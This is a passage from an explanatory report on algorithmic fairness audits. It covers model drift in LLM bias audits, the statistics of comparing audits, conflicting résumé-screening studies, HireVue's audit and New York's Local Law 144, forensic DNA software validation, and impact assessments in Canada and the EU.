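| French name rather than white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university rather than American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The nine effects that Facchini tested, taken together, changed over the year by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect changed significantly in the stricter analysis, which accounts for the small number of names (36) and for testing nine effects at once. A 2025 finding that the model favoured founders from elite universities would still have been correct a year later, though the size of that advantage had probably changed. The advantage for French names may have disappeared.

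Facchini couldn't determine what caused the change. OpenAI may have altered how it ran the model, which the paper calls version drift, or served a different model under the same name, which it calls product drift. The 2025 responses also included no record of which model produced them.

The newer models differed more. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave them about €30,000 more when it funded them. In its 2026 successor, the gap in funding decisions was 33 points and the gap in amounts was about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have recorded a large improvement. Three of the four comparisons between an old model and its successor, including DeepSeek's, span a year, so they can't separate the effect of the new version from the effect of time.

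Some results changed within five weeks. The elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop in GPT-5.6 Sol may be noise, since its figure had moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. If so, one run doesn't reliably describe that model even on the day of the audit.

The elite advantage itself appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch when Facchini added five other businesses. Facchini uses these results to develop a theory of "evidence anchoring", in which the bias is shared by a whole class of models and persists, but audit evidence applies only to the model tested and expires when the provider changes it. Facchini worked out the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds are consistent with it but don't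 test it independently.

Providers give little warning before they retire or replace a model. OpenAI and Mistral both state that they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and both gave three months' notice for the models in this study. Google states no notice period for its stable versions. On 8 October 2026 it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year.

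### Why comparing two audits takes more data

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 people from each of two groups and finds selection rates of 50% and 45%. The gap is 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it is probably real. A year later, a second audit of the same size finds rates of 50% and 48%. The measured gap is 3 points smaller, but the margin of error on that change is about 6.2 points, so the true gap may have shrunk, stayed the same or grown.

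Detecting a change in the gap from one audit to the next is harder than detecting the gap itself, because the difference between two audits has twice the variance of a single audit and the change is usually smaller than the gap. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a halving of a 5-point gap as reliably as the gap itself. The extra variance doubles the number of people needed, and the smaller effect quadruples it, so each audit needs eight times as many people.

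Running the old and new versions on the same people can reduce noise, because the two sets of results share some of the sampling error. Ceross and Zhu (2026) examine this design in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. They take the size of the gap between two groups' error rates under the updated model, subtract the size of the gap under the original model, and average the result over several reporting periods.

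The estimated change in disparity can be wrong on average, even with random samples. In one of their examples, the original model flags 50% of both groups, so its true gap is zero. The update flags 50% of one group and 55% of the other, so disparity has grown by 5 points. The auditor samples 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other. The original model's measured rates will almost never be equal, and because the auditor records only the size of the gap, not its direction, the differences can't cancel out. The measured gap averages 1.99 points instead of zero. The updated model's gap averages about 5.04, so the expected estimate of the increase is 3.05 points instead of 5. Averaging ten periods cuts the spread of the estimates by about two-thirds but leaves them centred on 3.05, so more periods would make the auditor more confident in a wrong estimate.

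Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits, each covering ten periods with 1,250 people per period, to test whether an audit could show if disparity in true positive rates had changed by more than half a percentage point. With a standard method of calculating the margin of error, 1,919 audits were inconclusive, 78 were right and three were wrong. Another common method gave 376 right answers and 43 wrong ones on the same data. In 13 of the wrong ones, the audit found that the update had cut disparity by more than half a point when it had not. Among audits that reached a conclusion, 3.7% were wrong with the first method and 10.3% with the second. A company that wants to report an improvement could therefore choose the method more likely to show one.

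Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors report five things: the exact comparison, how they sampled people and obtained outcomes, the uncertainty and how they calculated it, the smallest change that matters (fixed beforehand), and each group's rates. Auditors need each group's rates because the gap between groups can shrink when the better-treated group starts to do worse. The evidence comes mainly from simulations with simple models, so the error rates may not carry over to commercial systems. The method also requires a working copy of the old model, so Facchini could not have used it on the three models that were no longer available.

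### Résumé audits that point in opposite directions

Since 2024 researchers have run the matched-résumé test on language models, and their results appear to conflict. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that their similarity can be measured. They put names on more than 500 real résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each job description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

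Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the opposite when they asked chat models whether to interview a candidate. When gaps appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12%.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave one prompt to 14 models and compared 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

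The choice of names explains much of the conflict. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as their Black names, to reflect the US population. When they switched to equally common names, the same models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models seem to respond to how common a name is as well as to the race it suggests. The first test is closer to what an employer would see, because real applicants' names differ in frequency, but the second is better at isolating race.

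Prompts change the size of the gap. With short, simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, Karvonen and Marks found almost no gap. When they added a description of Meta taken from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6% to 9%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A company could therefore honestly pass a test that uses a simple prompt, then create a gap by adding a description of itself. In these experiments, no prompt reversed the direction of the gap.

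Results also depend on the model. Gao and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, and some models gave positive results while others gave negative ones. They suggest that developers' later training pushed models away from the pattern in older data, and then towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the panel includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the claim that older models favoured white names depends entirely on it.

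The choice of baseline can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés with names against the same résumés without them. Adding a name that suggested any of three racial groups lowered one Gemini model's score for a weak résumé and raised a Claude model's scores for two stronger résumés. A test that compared only Black and white names could miss both effects.

I think most of the apparent conflict comes from test design and from comparing two kinds of software. When the names are equally common, Wilson and Caliskan's results lean the same way as the later ones. Among chat models released since 2024, the two larger studies agree on the direction of the disparity, and the prompt seems to account for much of the difference in size. Nobody has run the same models with every combination of prompt and name list, so we can't say exactly how much each contributes. All of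 these disparities were measured on test sets, and none of the researchers tested an employer's own screening system.

The reversal of the racial gap also limits Facchini's theory. The advantage for elite universities persisted from model to model, but the racial gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and to roughly zero in GPT-5.4-mini. An auditor can't assume that a whole class of models shares a bias until it has appeared in several generations.

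### Platform audits and the Digital Services Act

There is little direct evidence on whether audits of online platforms replicate. Facchini cites one relevant case, a study of ride-sharing by Mejia and Parker. Earlier researchers had found that drivers discriminated when they received a request, and the platforms then changed what drivers could see at that point. Mejia and Parker no longer found discrimination in the response to requests, but they found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted, which repeating only the earlier test would have missed.

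Repeated audits can also disagree when the platform hasn't changed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) cites research showing that small choices, such as the settings of a test account or the length of a session, can alter an auditor's conclusions. If a second audit gives a different result, the auditor has to rule out differences in those choices before concluding that the algorithm changed.

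The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports, published in late 2024, for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers, watched procedures and repeated some of them. These checks show that a control exists and works at the time of the audit. They suit a company's ledger, which keeps working the same way unless someone deliberately changes it. A recommendation algorithm's output also changes with its users' behaviour, so accurate documentation is weaker evidence of what people will see next month.

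Solarova and colleagues found that auditors used inconsistent methods for the same legal duties and often lacked technical depth. The rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no thresholds, so auditors have to decide how much testing is enough. Relying on a platform's own explanations is risky. In one study, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

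Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them. This would test the algorithm's behaviour directly, but the results would depend on how the auditors set up the accounts and would describe the platform only at the time of the test. Auditors would have to repeat the simulations during the year to keep up with changes.

### Keeping the evidence current

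Facchini suggests two ways to make audit evidence last longer. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, which works if the property persists. Or regulators could oblige providers to keep fixed versions stable, give notice of changes, and state in every response which model produced it. A customer could then match each decision to an audited version and order a new audit when the version changes. The EU's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, but as Facchini reads it, the Act sets no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

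Using a fixed version is the simplest step, but the customer misses improvements while using it and is only partly protected from changes. Of the providers Facchini studied, only Anthropic promises without restriction that a fixed version stays the same, and even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the model name in its responses did not, so a version record wouldn't have revealed the change. Providers also shut down fixed versions. OpenAI released gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in April 2025 and will shut it down in January 2027. An organisation can avoid such shutdowns by running an open model on its own computers, if it can afford the equipment and staff.

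Re-auditing after each announced change is quick when the test uses invented applicants. Claude Fable 5.1 completed one full set of 5,400 calls in about an hour. Re-auditing takes far longer when the auditor needs real outcomes. Checking a new version of COMPAS against re-arrests would take two years, and the county might have updated the software again by then. Unannounced changes wouldn't trigger a re-audit.

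Continuous monitoring can catch unannounced changes, but frequent testing produces false alarms. If an unchanged system has a 5% chance of failing each weekly test, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Statistical methods can control this risk, but they make detection slower. Reading a model's explanations cannot replace measuring its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

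An auditor can also examine the maker's process, such as whether it tests every version before release and who can stop a launch. These findings can stay valid across many versions, because the procedure may stay the same while the software changes. But this kind of audit requires the maker's cooperation, and a sound procedure doesn't guarantee fair results, as the pymetrics models showed.

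## Can an audit lend legitimacy to a system that should not be used?

An audit can make people trust a system more than the findings justify. Critics call this audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a contested system look acceptable. The charge can refer to several problems, and each needs its own evidence. The auditor may have examined too little, the company paying the auditor may have influenced the result, or someone may have misreported the findings. The auditor may also have checked whether the system was fair when the dispute was about whether anyone should use it.

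Audit-washing is easier when the word "audit" is used loosely. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu point out in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) that laws and policies use it both for a company's assessment of itself and for a rigorous, independent review with access to the data.

### HireVue's auditor and HireVue's press release

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and online games. In April and May 2020, ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, did an audit for HireVue of one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for hiring people early in their careers. The software scored applicants in eight areas, such as adaptability and cognitive ability. The employer then ranked applicants by score, interviewed those at the top in person, rejected those at the bottom, and had a human reviewer consider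 the rest.

According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the auditors read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They agreed a list of fixes with the company. They concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and reported that the software gave applicants the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. This is a weaker test than checking whether high scorers do the job well. If the reviewers mark down a regional accent, software that agrees with them will mark it down too.

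HireVue (2021) published the result in a press release on 12 January 2021. The release differs from the auditor's report on several points.

| | ORCAA | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use case, "not a comprehensive audit" | ORCAA "Reviews HireVue's AI Algorithms" |
| Typical of the business? | "Not necessarily common or representative" | "A representative use case" |
| Assessments built for particular clients | Left out | Not mentioned |
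| Progress on fixes | Accepted on HireVue's word | Not mentioned |

HireVue quoted the headline finding accurately, said that the audit concerned early-career hiring, and linked to the full report. But it misreported the audit by using the word "representative" and omitting caveats. In a blog post in *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), used the word more narrowly, calling the product "a representative pre-built assessment", which may have been true. She later told The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that HireVue had not limited its access. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, and a case chosen for being hard is unlikely to be typical.

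Geiger and colleagues accused HireVue of keeping its analysis of applicants' faces out of the audit. But ORCAA's audit report lists visual features among the concerns people raised, and notes that HireVue had begun removing those features, one model at a time, before the audit. The auditors reported no test, however, of whether scoring faces had ever been justified.

It is harder to show that payment influenced the result. ORCAA ended its report by praising HireVue for volunteering for an audit, but it also stated the limits of its work plainly, and the overstatement came from HireVue. Payment may matter more by giving clients control over publication. The Markup reported that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover such audits, and O'Neil said she couldn't comment on HireVue's audit. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, had turned down work when companies insisted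 on reviewing the audit before its release.

Companies also choose whether to have an audit. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they couldn't fix. So published voluntary audits probably come disproportionately from companies that expect to do well.

### New York's audit law

New York City tried to remove that choice by law. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them tested every year by an independent auditor. Employers must also publish a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability.

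The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Employers also largely decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

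For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). A missing report didn't prove a breach, because the employer might not have used such a tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the law, or might have audited the tool and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

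In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", criticising the city agency's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said that the agency had trouble spotting breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that among 32 companies, the agency had found one case of possible non-compliance and the Comptroller's team found 17.

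Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 published audits for *Auditing the Audits*. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and many had missing demographic data, unclear pooling of results, or figures based on test data instead of real applicants. The metric can also mislead. For tools that score applicants, auditors report the share of each group scoring above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants.

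Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% and 6%. The ratio is then 0.43, but the published audit would still show 0.92.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a low ratio has good reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Gerchick and colleagues add that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule, depending on how applicants with no recorded race or sex had fared.

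Companies and journalists have overstated what audits under New York City's Local Law 144 show. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports saying the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Harver, which supplies the pymetrics assessments, says in a public summary that an audit by BABL AI found they "meet the required standards for fairness" and that its tools are "fair and unbiased". The law sets no such standards. Older pymetrics data also looked reassuring when pooled across jobs, but less so when Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately.

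New York City's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). A careless or compliant auditor could exploit this freedom, but some auditors do more than the law requires. Lam and colleagues (2024), who perform these audits professionally, argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that calculations alone can't capture the effects of bias. They also require evidence of how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks.

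### DNA software that met its standard

Detailed standards are the usual remedy for weak audits, and forensic science already has a detailed standard for the software that interprets mixed DNA samples. The software compares two explanations, for example that a sample came from the suspect and two strangers or that it came from three strangers, and calculates how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. The analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and that estimate can change the result considerably. By March 2025, laboratories had used the leading program, STRmix, in more than 690,000 cases worldwide, according to its makers.

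Before using such a program on real cases, a laboratory has to run its own validation study, partly to find the operational range, the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that the program works. The 2020 standard ASB 018 sets out what the study should cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these studies as audits and compares five public reports with the standard. All five could reasonably count as compliant, but they fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

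ASB 018 calls for tests of the whole process, including the people who run it, but the laboratories mainly tested the software. Its drafters wanted laboratories to restrict the program's use wherever it failed, but the laboratories set no such limits and avoided describing errors as failures in their reports. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues blame the drafting of the standard, which leaves important concepts undefined. Laboratories can also follow its instructions to "address" or "consider" certain factors with little or no testing.

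The missing limits matter in court. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had established. If a laboratory has set no limits, a defendant can't make that argument. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, by contrast, the court found that the software complied with ASB 018 and other standards, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence.

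This is the best-documented case of an audit standard lending credibility, but the evidence is a qualitative reading of five reports. Jin and colleagues did not test the software or identify a wrongful conviction. The laboratories were also judging a tool they wanted to use, so the effect of vague wording can't be separated from that of self-interest.

### When fairness is not what people dispute

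A perfectly designed audit can still address the wrong question. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under the ACLU's test method. But much of the opposition to Clearview concerned how it obtained photographs of people's faces, which led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union. Equal accuracy would not resolve that objection, and it would make the software more useful for surveillance.

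The dispute over HireVue was partly about whether its software should be used at all. According to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, the privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue claimed to judge applicants' qualifications from their appearance with a secret algorithm. A World Economic Forum article, *We're using AI more and more for hiring* (2021), called facial analysis in interviews a task "far beyond the limits of what AI can do". If so, HireVue's software could pass a fairness test without being able to judge qualifications, just as a program that rejected applicants at random could.

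The argument for refusing a system instead of repairing it starts from the claim that some uses are wrong, or worthless, even if every group has the same error rate. On this view, an auditor who takes the system's use for granted can recommend only repairs. A repaired system is easier to defend, so the audit makes it harder to stop.

ORCAA's audit of HireVue led to a change of doubtful value. HireVue sent about 5% of videos to human reviewers because the videos contained too little to score. Minority candidates were over-represented in this group, mainly because they gave more very short answers. In response, HireVue had the software score short answers too, which closed the gap in referrals to human reviewers. ORCAA did not report whether those candidates then did better or worse than they had with a human reviewer.

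The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that audits leave the work of accountability to the people with the fewest resources, while Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others develop their own auditing tools and help define the practice. It also argues that companies can absorb the cost of a required procedure, whereas a ban would force them to change. AI Now also quotes Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who worry that people will stop asking whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly.

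AI Now distinguishes broad audits from inspections in which regulators apply a clear legal standard. The UK's privacy regulator investigated Clearview, fined it more than £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on UK residents, though the company appealed.

ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026) describes how a commissioned audit might protect a harmful system. The company can cite the audit in court, tell the public that the system is fair and reassure its own staff, while regulators may conclude that they needn't investigate further. The post proposes giving affected communities the power to refuse a system. The mechanism it describes is plausible, but its evidence is poor. It misreports ProPublica's 45% regression figure as a gap in false positive rates, and it claims that developers responded to the hospital audit by removing race from the software, which had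 never used race. It cites no case in which a regulator dropped an inquiry because of an audit.

Gender Shades is evidence against the claim that audits displace bans, because it helped campaigners win restrictions on face recognition as well as fixes to the technology. AI Now itself credits audits by journalists and independent researchers with galvanising opposition to harmful systems. The displacement argument is more convincing for audits that a company commissions or a law requires, because the company or the law then decides in advance what question the audit will answer.

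Refusing to use a system can also do harm if the alternative is worse. New York's law does not require disclosure of bias among human recruiters, and ORCAA noted that hiring by individual judgement is harder to audit than a documented model. The case for refusal is therefore strongest when a system measures nothing relevant or depends on data its maker had no right to collect, and weaker when the system performs a legitimate task badly but people would do no better.

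### Independent auditors with a right of access

O'Neil defended judging a system by its results in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She was answering academics who had argued that auditors need access to a system's internals. She wrote that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find out why. An auditor who is also paid to fix the problems would have a reason to find only fixable ones. Her firm uses all the historical data it can get, so it can see how real people fared.

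This is a good answer to the charge that an audit without access to the code is too narrow. The auditor still needs access to the company's records, which the company has to hand over or a regulator has to demand. It also describes a stricter test than the one in ORCAA's HireVue report, which relied on interviews, documents and the company's own tests. O'Neil does not claim that every system can be audited. According to the AI Now Institute, she said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse.

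Outside audits have a stronger record of leading to change than commissioned ones. Raji and colleagues credit third-party investigations with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and the recall or radical redesign of products. They add that NIST had not measured demographic differences in its regular face-recognition tests until Gender Shades prompted it to. These are selected successes, and they don't estimate how many audits had no effect.

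A survey of audits in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields identifies the features that matter. Someone other than the company should choose the auditor and set the auditor's pay. Auditors need a legal right to data, protection from retaliation, clear standards and a duty to publish. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) suggests evaluating auditors too, and perhaps accrediting them.

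The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms. But Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that traditional auditing firms may standardise the audits the Act requires and subcontract parts of them, leaving little room for the inventive methods researchers have developed.

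Access to code may also reveal less than expected. X, the social media platform, published much of its recommendation code and said that outsiders could use it to predict reasonably accurately what users would see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code backwards from a user's timeline and reached 13 dead ends where the code relied on models, lists or settings that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also can't confirm that published code is the code a company runs. A right of access therefore has to cover settings, models and records of decisions as well as source code.

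### Whether audit-washing works

There is much better evidence that companies overstate audits than that anyone believes their claims. HireVue's announcement about its audit partly backfired. The Markup reported that Fast Company, VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review criticised the company for mischaracterising the audit. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, a trade article for personnel managers, reported the favourable finding with the caveat that the audit was not comprehensive. HireVue's customers may have reacted differently from the press. Its chief executive told Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that about 20% of them used the scoring feature and that it was becoming more popular, but he didn't attribute this to the audit.

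Some employers stopped using automated hiring tools after New York's law took effect, even though the city was not enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The legitimation argument doesn't predict this. Press coverage grew more critical, with later articles reporting that the law had largely failed, and the Comptroller responded to the shortage of published audits by criticising the agency responsible. An audit requirement can evidently deter use and attract scrutiny as well as offer reassurance.

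The *Anderson* ruling is the most direct evidence of official acceptance, because the court named compliance with standards as a reason to admit the software's results. But compliance was one of several factors, and the judge might have admitted the evidence without it. Measuring the effect of claiming compliance would require comparing similar admissibility rulings with and without such a claim. For hiring tools, a researcher could show job applicants the same software with and without a statement that an auditor had found it fair, and see whether the statement reduced objections.

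## How well do algorithmic impact assessments foresee harm?

An audit needs a system to test, so its findings often come after the system has begun to affect people. An algorithmic impact assessment, by contrast, is a structured forecast, made before or during deployment, of whom a system may affect and how. Officials in Amsterdam published forecasts for a welfare algorithm and then ran a pilot, so researchers can compare the predictions with what happened.

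### From environmental law to algorithms

Algorithmic impact assessments borrow their method from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must describe how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" before going ahead. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) concede that these environmental impact statements haven't solved environmental problems, but credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complex science.

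Privacy regulators later adopted the idea. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation planning risky uses of personal data has to assess the risks first and consult the regulator if those risks are high. But it doesn't have to show the assessment to the public or to outside researchers.

Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, proposed that before acquiring a system, American public agencies publish a description of it, assess its likely effects on fairness and on the communities concerned, and plan how outside researchers could study it. The public could then comment, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. The agency would repeat the process later. Because the process starts before anyone signs a contract, the public can still ask whether the agency should use the system at all, a question that critics say commissioned audits leave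 out.

The proposal covers systems that agencies use without buying. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the platform less visible to the city council. The mayor's office declined to renew the agreement after the press reported on it.

### Canada's questionnaire

Since April 2019, a Canadian federal directive has required impact assessments for software that makes, or helps officials make, administrative decisions about people or businesses. The responsible department fills in an online questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and publishes the second version.

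The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about effects on people and the environment up to 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as checks on data quality and ways to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels.

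| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Software may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person decides | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person decides | Treasury Board |

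The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025. Under the 2023 text, departments also had to tell people about the software at Level II and above.

A system that scores 90 risk points, or 53%, is at Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, the score stays the same and a person has to make each decision. With 62 points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the software may decide alone. A department can therefore avoid one of the main safeguards, human decision-making, by promising enough others.

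Consultation with affected people carries little weight in the scoring. It is worth up to 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department can earn the deduction with the other 67 alone. The system's effects also carry limited weight. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. Real systems would get points in other areas, but the example shows how much a score can understate the severity of a system's possible effects on people.

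Officials who don't know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes a system look safer. As a check, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to validate the answers first. But review is required only from Level II up, so a department whose low-scoring answers put its system in Level I doesn't need a reviewer.

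One published form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning system used in processing benefit claims. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I, so the department did not need to get expert review or notify claimants. That score would be 18% of the maximum on the current scale and 24% on an earlier version of the tool, which had a maximum of 126 points. Two more points would have taken it past 25% on the earlier version.

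### The quality of the assessments

There is little evidence on how well departments complete these forms. When the tool was new, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. It also reported criticism that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. During the directive's third review, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for better assessments that were easier to find, and for a study of whether the existing requirements worked. The government has since written a guide to make answers more consistent, and its *Progress on AI in government* reports that the questions about systems and their impacts are now more detailed. These steps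 suggest that officials saw room for improvement, but they don't show how often the answers were wrong.

Two analyses from 2021 give reasons to doubt that algorithmic impact assessments foresee harm well. In *Assembling Accountability*, Emanuel Moss and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society argue that assessors construct "impacts" so that they can measure them, and that these can differ from the harms people experience. For example, a department could assess the accuracy of a benefits system and miss the distress of having to prove one's innocence. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that companies have discretion to weaken the assessments, and that fear of liability and the pursuit of profit will push them to do so. He still expects some benefit, because even imperfect documents can teach regulators how companies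 build and test their systems. Both arguments are plausible, but neither analysis measures how accurately the assessments predict harm.

### The EU's version

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The rule covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups risk, and how people will oversee it. They also have to plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Once the assessment is done, they have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

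Unlike Canada's questionnaire, Article 27 has no scores or levels. An organisation that forecasts a serious risk takes on no extra duties under the article, although the Act's other rules for high-risk systems still apply. The article itself also doesn't require anyone to consult the people affected.

Nobody can yet say how well the assessments required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act predict harm. The duty to carry them out was due to start on 2 August 2026 with the other high-risk rules. Parliament and the Council adopted amendments to the Act in June 2026, according to EPR's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Simplification Position*, and Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) says they delay those rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies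 to the uses that Article 27 covers, such as public benefits and credit.

### Where the forecasts come from

Assessors draw on past cases, the views of people who may be affected, and the judgement of officials and outside experts. Sometimes they test a prototype on old records. Safety researchers build threat models from more specialised sources, such as experts on weapons or computer security, and start from one severe harm. An impact assessment starts from a particular system and covers many possible harms, including lost income, invaded privacy and damaged dignity. That breadth helps with harms that nobody would think to model in detail, but an assessor can list "discrimination" as a risk without explaining which step of the process would cause it.

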